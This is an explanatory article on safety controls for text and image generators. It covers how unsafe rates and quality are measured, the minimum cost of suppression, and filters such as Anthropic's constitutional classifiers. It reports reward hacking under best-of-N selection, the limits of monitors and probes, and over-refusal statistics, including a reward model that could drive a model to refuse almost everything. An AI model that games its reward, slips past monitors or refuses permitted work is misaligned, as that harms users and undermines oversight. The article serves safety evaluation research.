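# Safety knobs for generative models: suppressing harmful outputs while keeping quality

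## What a safety knob is and how its effects are measured

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images in response to a prompt. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution that assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to every possible output *y* given a prompt *x*. Running the model draws one *y* at random from this distribution. Developers usually want to make some outputs rare, such as sexual images, insults or instructions for making weapons. Most methods for doing this have a setting that controls how strongly they act. This setting is called a safety knob, its value is the suppression strength, and the model before suppression is the base model. Turning the knob up takes probability away from the unwanted outputs. Because probabilities must add up to one, other outputs become more likely, and the side effects of suppression depend largely on which ones.

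A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the sampler draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, *p*(*y* | *x*) = ∏ *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎). A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw, and the lower it is, the more they are concentrated on the most likely tokens.

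A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from a grid of pure random noise. In training, developers add noise to real pictures and teach a network to predict that noise, given a description of the picture. Generation runs the process backwards. The network predicts the noise in the current grid, the sampler removes part of it, and after some dozens of steps a picture has emerged. Most systems make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt *c* and one with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerate the difference between them:

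$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

Here *zₜ* is the grid at step *t*, and the guidance scale *ω* sets how strongly the prompt pulls on the picture.

### From one setting to a trade-off curve

Imagine an image service with a safety slider that runs from 0 to 10. At several settings the operator generates images for 1,000 risky prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones. The risky prompts give the unsafe rate, the share of outputs that a judge or detector marks as unwanted. The ordinary prompts give fidelity, meaning how far outputs that should not change keep the quality, accuracy and faithfulness to the prompt that the base model had. Suppose fidelity is simply the share of images that raters accept, and that a rival method has a slider of its own. With invented numbers:

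| Slider | A: unsafe rate | A: fidelity | B: unsafe rate | B: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 88% | 32% | 89% |
| 6 | 10% | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 10 | 2% | 55% | 10% | 70% |

One setting gives one point. A sweep over the settings gives a line of points, the trade-off curve, and a method is better the closer its curve lies to the corner with no unsafe outputs and undiminished fidelity. At slider 6, method A looks safer and method B looks more faithful, which settles nothing. The two sliders share no unit, so there is no reason to compare 6 with 6. At an equal unsafe rate of 20%, A keeps 88% fidelity and B keeps 84%; at 10% the gap is 80 to 70. Now A is plainly better. (Real curves can also cross, and then the answer depends on the unsafe rate the operator needs.)

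*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares methods at similar levels of preservation. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) judge their method by its whole trade-off curve between toxicity and usefulness. By contrast, a results table with one row per method shows only one point from each method's curve, so the reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the setting.

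A knob can sit in five places:

- Around the model, a filter scores the prompt or the finished output and blocks whatever exceeds a threshold.
- In sampling, a procedure shifts the token probabilities or the denoising steps while the output takes shape.
- In the weights, further training or a direct edit changes the network itself.
- In the training data, developers remove some of the unwanted material before training begins.
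- In the activations, a program adds a steering vector, a direction in the network's internal signals, while the model runs.

### Counting unsafe outputs

Unsafe rates from different papers are rarely comparable as printed, because they depend on the prompts used and on how the outputs are judged. Image researchers often take their prompts from I2P, a public collection that tends to draw out inappropriate pictures, and judge the results with NudeNet, a detector that finds exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. Papers differ in the score they require to count an image as unsafe. *TRCE* (2025) uses 0.45, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses 0.6 and *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses 0.7, so a body part found with confidence 0.5 counts as a failure in the first paper but not in the other two. For content beyond nudity,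 many papers add Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, which is a network that maps pictures and sentences into one shared space of vectors. Q16 checks whether an image lies nearer to a stored "safe" vector or to an unsafe one. *Beyond the Safety Tax* counts an image as unsafe if either tool flags it, so its rate is at least as high as it would be with either tool alone.

The detectors also make mistakes. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on real images and found 68% accuracy, with a missed-detection ratio of about 21% and a false-detection ratio of 0.11%. A detector that misses far more than it falsely flags makes every suppression method look better than it is. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three image safety classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images, and the classifiers matched the labels on 59.0%, 73.5%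 and 89.2% of them. Using the same detector to steer generation and to grade the results can also bias the scores. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance* guards against this by grading again with an unrelated classifier. The scores shift somewhat, but the method keeps its lead.

For text, another language model usually does the marking. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six such judges on the same material. The judges gave fairly similar ratings to requests about violence and crime, and each rated fewer than 10% of them safe. On requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, one judge rated 13% safe and another 81%. Pooling judges helps. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) found that a majority vote of five models matched the human consensus on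 harm in 89.6% of cases, and most of the disagreements were over borderline severity. A model judge can probably detect a large drop in blatant harm, but it is unreliable for measuring small differences in borderline cases.

Researchers still use human ratings as the standard for checking other measures, but rating is slow, so samples stay small. In *SHIFT* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 images per concept without knowing which model had made each one. With 120 images and a true rate of 10%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about five percentage points in either direction.

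### Three costs that are easy to confuse

A knob can make a system refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill aphids. It can also worsen outputs on prompts unrelated to the suppressed content, for example by making a picture of a mountain lake look flat or giving the wrong answer to a sum. Finally, it can break outputs on the prompts where it acts. Most operators want a request for a nude portrait to produce a clothed person, but the system could produce grey static instead.

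Detecting each of these costs requires a different kind of prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues build this distinction into their method with three sets of examples: a source set of unwanted behaviour, a target set of wanted behaviour, and a control set of neutral material that should stay unchanged. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) likewise tests nudity prompts from I2P separately from everyday captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. A single quality figure that combines the two groups of prompts can hide a collapse in quality on one of them.

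### Damage to unrelated images

The usual yardstick for image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers. FID then compares the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of those numbers across a set of reference images *r* and a set of generated ones *g*:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

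A lower FID is better. FID describes a whole set of images, not individual ones, and its formula does not include the prompts, so a model can score well while drawing the wrong things, as *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (2025) points out. It also uses only means and covariances. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) optimised batches of noise until those two statistics matched those of real photographs. The results look like static but scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by an equally large set of genuine photographs.

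The choice of reference images matters as much. *TRCE* measures FID against the base model's own pictures, so its score reflects how much the suppression changed them. *SafeDiffusion-R1* measures against COCO images, where the untouched base model already scores 37.35. The erasure method EraseDiff scores 307.70, which is clearly severe damage. Another method, FMN, scores 38.10, which is close enough to the base model that judging the difference requires knowing how much FID varies by chance. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained 25 copies of one image model that differed only in their random seeds, sampled each copy ten times, and got scores from 33.59 to 35.69. They advise treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Most of the spread came from retraining, so a knob that acts only in sampling should face less noise than one that changes the weights. The experiment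 used a different kind of model from those in most safety papers, so the exact threshold may not carry over.

CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, which FID does not. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) defined it for judging captions as 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0), where **c** and **v** are CLIP's vectors for the text and the image. (Image papers often report the cosine without the factor of 2.5.) It works well on plain content. When the researchers swapped one noun in a caption for a wrong one, the true caption scored higher 87% of the time. But it is a weak guide to quality. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that CLIP's training favours simple pictures over richly detailed ones. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of repeated image editing, CLIP score rose slightly over five rounds of edits while the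 quality that people perceived fell by 44.2%. A knob could therefore make every picture blander without lowering the CLIP score. The score is even harder to interpret on risky prompts, because a model that declines to draw a requested nude should match the prompt less well.

### Damage to unrelated text

Perplexity is the measure of text quality that needs the least computation. A reference language model computes the probability of each token in the generated text, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A value of 17 means that the tokens had a geometric mean probability of 1 in 17. Very high values usually mean broken text, but lower values are not always better.

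Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show why that conclusion fails. Write *q* for the distribution of the generated text and *p* for the reference model. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + H(q)\right)$$

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far *q* has moved from *p*. The entropy *H*(*q*) measures how varied the generated text is. Only the KL term measures a defect, but lowering either term lowers perplexity. If a setting cuts entropy by 0.3 nats per token and leaves the KL term unchanged, perplexity falls by 26% but the text is no closer to the reference. Even a model that repeats itself can score very well. Pynadath and colleagues reversed the ranking of three small language models just by choosing different temperatures, and the entropies all looked normal. A safety knob that pushes a model towards stock phrases would likewise improve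 perplexity while making the writing worse.

Pynadath and colleagues' remedy is also a curve. They sweep the temperature, plot perplexity against entropy, and compare models at matched values. If two models have equal perplexity, the one with higher entropy must have the smaller KL term. The target is ordinary web text, which has a median entropy of about 5.47 and a perplexity of about 17, and going below those values is not an improvement. The method's main weakness is that it estimates entropy from word frequencies alone, so shuffling the words of every text would leave the estimate unchanged. The estimate can therefore rank two models in the wrong order, even though they defend it as an upper bound on the true entropy.

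Perplexity does not measure whether an answer is correct. Researchers measure that with benchmark accuracy, the share of questions in a fixed test that the model gets right. The loss of general ability after safety training (the "safety tax") usually appears as a fall in this number. A fall is more informative than a steady score, because many tests no longer separate good models from very good ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found 29 of 60 common benchmarks highly saturated, and a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

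### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining or watering down a harmless request. A harm classifier cannot detect it because a needless refusal is itself safe text, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes, so researchers have built separate tests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe counterparts to catch models that answer everything. People sorted the replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Any direct attempt at an answer counted as compliance, even if it was inaccurate, so the test measures whether a model tries to answer but not how good the answer is.

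*OR-Bench* (2024) generated tens of thousands of such prompts automatically. Both tests are still in use, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages their results. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) mentions that XSTest may be getting too easy. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Yuan, Nie and colleagues extended XSTest to 340 safe prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of them. When they placed prompts inside long conversations, where a game or a translation exercise makes a suspicious question innocent, the same model complied fully only a little over 60% of the time. *ORFuzz* (2025) automatically found 1,855 harmless prompts that trigger refusals, and ten models refused them at an average rate of 63.56%. Because these prompts were selected for triggering refusals, that figure doesn't estimate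 how often ordinary users meet one.

A low refusal rate is not good in itself either. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in how dangerous the target protein is. Nineteen models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these prompts. Grok 4.20 best separated the dangerous versions from the benign ones, but it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models in the panel also hedged and then helped on the most dangerous versions, which a yes-or-no count of refusals does not record.

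### Broken outputs where suppression acts

This side effect gets the least attention, partly because the standard tools count it as a success. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found that NudeNet and Q16 often classify images that have collapsed into meaningless noise as safe. FID on ordinary captions misses the collapse because it happens on other prompts. Kil and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to sort each image into one of four classes: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, or not relevant to the prompt. Noise falls into the last class, so it no longer counts as a success.

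Evaluations of text models have the same gap. Automated over-refusal tests often search replies for stock apologies, and harm classifiers search them for harmful content. If a language model answered every risky prompt with incoherent text, its replies would contain neither, and it would score as both safe and not prone to over-refusal.

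## The smallest change that suppression requires

The size of the smallest change to the output distribution that removes every unwanted output depends only on how often the base model produces such outputs, and a short calculation gives it exactly. Any change beyond this minimum comes from the method used, and a better method could in principle avoid it.

### Removing every unwanted output

Suppose the base model *p* gives an unwanted output with probability *e* on some prompt. A new distribution *q* that never does so must put all its probability on the set *A* of acceptable outputs. The closest such *q* is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model:

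$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The obvious candidate is the base model conditioned on the output being acceptable. This distribution, *p_A*, gives unwanted outputs zero probability and divides the probability of every other output by 1 − *e*, so that the total is one again. Substituting *p*(*y*) = (1 − *e*) *p_A*(*y*) into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_A) - \ln(1-e)$$

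KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore −ln(1 − *e*), and only *q* = *p_A* reaches it. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove this for text in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) proves the same for continuous distributions, such as those of image generators.

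If the base model misbehaves 1% of the time, the minimum is about 0.01 nats. For a much worse case, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, generated ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator. NudeNet or Q16 flagged 39% of the images, and *e* = 0.39 gives a minimum of 0.49 nats. (That 39% is an average over very different prompts, and the average cost is higher than the cost of the average. If half the prompts had *e* = 0.78 and the other half had *e* = 0, the mean would be 0.76 nats.)

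Conditioning makes every acceptable output more likely by the same factor, 1/(1 − *e*), so the odds between any two of them stay the same. In Kim and colleagues' example, a base model gives South America 100 times the probability of Africa as the place where potatoes were first cultivated, and the ratio is still 100 after conditioning. On a prompt where the base model never misbehaves, nothing changes. Suppression therefore doesn't mathematically require needless refusals or worse answers to unrelated questions. Broken outputs on risky prompts can become more common, but only by the factor 1/(1 − *e*), which is 1.64 for *e* = 0.39. This limit is weak only where the base model nearly always misbehaves. At *e* = 0.99, the factor is 100 and the minimum change is 4.6 nats.

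A very simple procedure achieves this ideal: draw an output, discard it if it is unwanted, and draw again until one is acceptable. The procedure returns a given acceptable output *y* on the first draw with probability *p*(*y*), on the second with probability *e p*(*y*), on the third with probability *e*² *p*(*y*), and so on. These terms add up to *p*(*y*)/(1 − *e*), which is exactly *p_A*(*y*). The average number of draws is 1/(1 − *e*), or 1.01 for *e* = 0.01 and 1.64 for *e* = 0.39. (The cost in nats is just the logarithm of this number.)

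Redrawing takes many attempts when acceptable outputs are rare. Kim and colleagues required the word "amazing" in 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Only 0.23% of the texts contained it, so each success took about 435 draws. They then trained a second model to approximate the conditioned distribution and redrew from that instead. This cut the average to 2.4 draws, but the results departed slightly from the ideal. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) saves draws by avoiding openings that have already led to failure.

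### Turning suppression up gradually

An operator may prefer to keep some unwanted outputs in exchange for a smaller change. Give each output a score *r*(*y*), called its reward, which is higher for better outputs. Then choose the *q* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where λ is the price of moving away from the base model. The solution multiplies each output's probability by exp(*r*/λ) and rescales:

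$$q_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

We can check this by taking logarithms, which gives *r*(*y*) = λ ln(*q_λ*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) + λ ln *Z*. Substituting this into the objective gives λ ln *Z* − λ KL(*q* ‖ *q_λ*), which is largest when *q* = *q_λ*.

Now let every unwanted output have a reward of −1 and every other output a reward of 0. The new unsafe rate is

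$$e_\lambda = \frac{e \cdot e^{-1/\lambda}}{1 - e + e \cdot e^{-1/\lambda}}$$

where the *e* in the exponentials is the usual constant 2.718. For a base rate of 0.39:

| λ | Unsafe rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 39% | 0 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 0.44 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0.49 |

So λ is a safety knob, and smaller values mean stronger suppression. Halving the unsafe rate takes less than a fifth of the change needed to eliminate unsafe outputs, while going from 8% to zero takes about as much as going from 39% to 8%. Later reductions require more change because removing one more percentage point takes about 0.01/λ nats, which doubles each time λ halves.

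### How close real methods come

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, work out the largest reward gain that any method can achieve for a given KL divergence. Their main result follows from the logarithm above. Average it once under *q_λ* and once under *p*, then subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_p[r] = \lambda\,\left[\mathrm{KL}(q_\lambda \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\lambda)\right]$$

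The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the example with λ = 1, the two terms are 0.093 and 0.107. They add up to 0.20, which is exactly the fall in the unsafe rate from 0.39 to 0.19. Earlier work gave only an upper bound, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

A developer can evaluate the formula with samples from the base model and doesn't need samples from the ideal model, which nobody has. The developer draws many answers to a prompt, scores each one, and weights it by exp(*r*/λ). The weighted average reward minus the plain average is the best possible gain at that λ, and the same samples also give the KL divergence. Repeating the calculation for many values of λ traces the whole frontier before any training. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for most of the range.

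Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this to test four methods. Best-of-N draws *N* answers and returns the one with the highest reward, leaving the model itself unchanged. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, which adjust the weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. The base model was Zephyr-7B, the prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection designed to draw out harmful answers, and a separately trained network supplied the rewards. These are the largest gains within the range of KL divergence that the estimate covers, 0 to 9.14 nats:

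| Method | Largest reward gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.76 | 100% |
| Best-of-N, *N* up to 10,000 | 2.72 | 98% |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 77% |
| PPO | 2.08 | 75% |
| DPO | 1.69 | 61% |

A second task, summarising Reddit posts with a smaller model, gave similar results. Best-of-N gained 0.385 out of a possible 0.387, and GRPO, the best of the trained methods, gained 0.282.

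The near-tie at the top of the table is partly an artifact of the estimation method. An estimate from 10,000 samples cannot cover KL divergences above ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and near that value it reduces to the best of the 10,000 samples, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. The middle of the curve is better evidence, because estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 samples almost coincide there and best-of-N still lies on or near the limit. If the estimated limit is too low at high KL divergence, the trained methods are even further from the true limit than they appear.

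The gap for GRPO is probably not due to poor tuning, since its 13 runs all peaked between 1.89 and 2.12. DPO's result is less certain because its best runs used the lowest learning rate in the sweep, so a wider sweep might have produced better results. DPO also doesn't train directly on the reward used to compare the methods. GRPO had a slightly higher peak than PPO, but PPO had the larger area under its curve in each of five repeated runs, so their ranking depends on which measure is used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't settle the cause of the overall gap, but they suggest that the trained methods may use too few samples per prompt or that the rewards may be poorly calibrated.

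Best-of-N does so well partly because it selects on reward alone, so two answers with the same reward keep their original relative odds. Training can change the style or length of answers in ways that increase KL divergence without raising the reward.

Researchers usually compute the KL divergence of best-of-N as ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) notes that this is only an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be far lower. For example, with a yes-or-no detector, ties broken at random, and *e* = 0.39, best-of-2 returns an unwanted output only when both draws are unwanted, which happens 15% of the time. The true KL divergence is 0.14 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. As *N* grows, the true value levels off at 0.49 while the formula rises without limit. Plotting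 best-of-N with the formula can make it look much less efficient than it is.

The main drawback of best-of-N is the compute it uses, since every request needs *N* generated answers and *N* calls to the reward model. Getting close to the limit at the far end of the safety experiment took almost 10,000 of each, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call impractical for deployment. The number is so large because the method is searching for the highest possible reward. Merely avoiding unwanted outputs takes far fewer draws, an average of 1.64 for *e* = 0.39.

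### When the scores are wrong

So far we have assumed that the rewards are correct, but in practice they come from a trained detector network that makes mistakes. If it gives an output the true reward plus some error, exp(*r*/λ) is multiplied by an extra factor, exp(error/λ). Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this factor governs how much true reward is lost, so the damage grows exponentially as the error rises or as λ is lowered to strengthen suppression.

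If one output in 1,000 in the earlier example is unwanted but receives a reward of +1 instead of −1, the unsafe rate at λ = 0.5 is 9.0%, compared with 8.0% when the scores are correct. At λ = 0.25 it is 9.2% instead of 1.2%. At λ = 0.1 it is 97%, because the model produces almost nothing but the overrated outputs. A yes-or-no detector limits the damage, since an unwanted output that it misses gets only the same reward as an acceptable one. If it missed a tenth of the unwanted outputs, the unsafe rate would level off at 6% however small λ became.

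The size of an error in the reward matters less than which outputs it affects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every reward has no effect, because the ranking of the outputs stays the same. Errors do harm when they favour bad outputs over good ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. If the true reward rises and then falls, the knob has a single best setting, and turning it further lowers the true reward.

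Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested this on real models. They drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 adversarial prompts, removed those that a safety filter rejected, and returned the highest-scoring of the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether the returned answer was harmful. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 9.1% at *N* = 1 to 13.4% at *N* = 256. With another reward model, and the same answers and filter, it fell to 6.8%. In both cases, 1.6 percentage points of the share at *N* = 256 came from prompts for which only harmful answers had passed the filter. Most failures happened because a harmful answer outscored a safe one that had also passed.

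One partial remedy is to stay close to the filtered base distribution. Wachi and colleagues prove that this limits how far selection can magnify the filter's misses, although it does not remove them. With the better reward model, however, their cautious method returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. The other partial remedy is to average several reward models. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, this shrinks independent errors in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but it does not remove errors that the models share.

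Shared errors are likely, partly because most reward models learn only from comparisons between pairs of answers. If raters compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never a refusal with a helpful answer, the data do not determine how the two kinds should score relative to each other. A reward model could fit every comparison perfectly and still rate all refusals far too high. Strong optimisation would then produce a model that refuses almost everything.

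### Where avoidable cost comes from

Even with a perfect detector, the minimum KL divergence is only a rough guide to lost quality, because it counts every change in probability, whether or not the change affects quality. Making every answer open with a greeting that the base model uses 1% of the time produces a KL divergence of 4.6 nats but does almost no harm. Lowering the chance of a correct sum from 99% to 90% is a serious loss, but produces only 0.14 nats if the wrong answers keep their relative odds. Two methods with the same unsafe rate and the same KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in fidelity, so researchers still have to measure fidelity directly.

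Real methods also cannot reach every distribution. Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) never brings a token's probability to exactly zero, so it cannot remove an output completely. A program can block a forbidden word at the moment it would appear, but this distorts the text around it. If the word is "malaria", the ideal model would be less likely to begin a sentence with "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", because such sentences often end in that word. A simple block leaves the opening as likely as before and forces a different ending. Kim and colleagues also prove that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, some combinations of model and constraint have an ideal distribution that no efficient token-by-token model can match.

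Prompting also departs from the ideal by reducing variety. When Kim and colleagues asked Gemma-2B to include "amazing" and discarded the texts that lacked it, the word clustered near the beginning and the texts were more alike. A measure of shared five-token sequences was 0.156, compared with 0.032 under the ideal distribution. Every remaining text contained the word, so checking only for compliance would not have revealed the loss of variety.

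Methods that can change the model in only a few ways face a further limit. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) study small changes under a fixed KL budget. To a first approximation, the fall in an unwanted event's probability depends on how closely the change in log-probabilities aligns with that event. If none of the available changes aligns well, altering other outputs uses up much of the budget. They prove that adding a suitable direction of change allows a strictly larger reduction under the same budget.

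## Filters and refusal thresholds around the model

A filter is the simplest safety knob because it doesn't change the model. When a classifier's score for a prompt or output exceeds a threshold, the system returns a refusal or sends the request to another model. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also blocks more harmless ones.

A filter doesn't change the base model outputs it lets through, so it can cause needless refusals but can't make unrelated outputs worse. With a perfect detector, an output filter that resampled whenever it blocked an output would sample from the ideal distribution described in the previous section. A prompt filter is cruder because it acts before the model has answered, so it also blocks suspicious questions that the model would have answered harmlessly.

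### Why rare harms produce many false alarms

A filter with low error rates can still block mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 1 in 10,000 of which is harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the requests it blocked would be harmful.

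In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

$$\frac{\text{harmless requests blocked}}{\text{harmful requests caught}} = \frac{1-b}{b} \cdot \frac{f}{d}$$

The first factor is 9,999 here, and changing the threshold does not affect it. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the same filter would block only one harmless request for every two harmful ones it caught.

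To see what the threshold does, assume that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the rates above. Moving the threshold then gives these results per million requests:

| Harmful requests caught | False alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Blocked per harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.015% | 150 | 1.6 |
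| 95% | 0.056% | 560 | 6 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 3.5% | 35,000 | 350 |

Raising the share of harmful requests caught from 99% to 99.9% stops roughly one more of them and blocks 30,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm that one request could do, which is why developers accept far more false alarms for biological weapons than for insults. Retraining the classifier, unlike changing the threshold, can improve every row of the table, because a better classifier moves the two bell curves further apart.

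### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters in commercial use come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called the "constitution". For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One scores the prompt. The other scores the answer after every token and cuts it off once the score crosses the threshold, so the system can show text to the user while the model is still writing.

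The first prototype was very hard to defeat, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues lengthened the list of permitted content, enlarged the training data and reset the thresholds. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, false alarms could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. In automated tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute rose by 23.7%.

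The fall from 44% to 0.38% overstates the improvement because the prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the later version covered only chemical ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38-point increase is also based on only 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.55 points. The increase was larger on questions about chemistry.

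Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successors to the original Constitutional Classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the system harder to defeat but increased its compute use by half. They offset that increase with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can have a low threshold, because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute but doesn't trigger a refusal.

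In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes the internal signals that the model has already computed for each token, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to give a score. For a mid-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system averages the scores of the probe and the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

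| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Queries refused | Serious failures found per 1,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The new design saves a lot of compute. If the older design added about as much as the 2025 figure of 23.7%, the new one adds less than 1%. The evidence that it reduces refusals is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073%, so most of the drop cannot come from the new architecture. Stricter calibration probably explains part of it, since they set thresholds for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The 0.05% and 0.38% figures also use different units, one counting conversations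 and the other single queries.

The security column is based on very few failures. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts against the final system. If that system failed at the same rate as the older design, they would expect to find between three and four, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

It is also unclear how far the success of probes generalises. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe nearly matched a much larger classifier on recorded attacks, but only with a specially designed training loss. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that such monitors do no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate.

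### One model behind two filters

Anthropic sells one model under two filter settings, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two.

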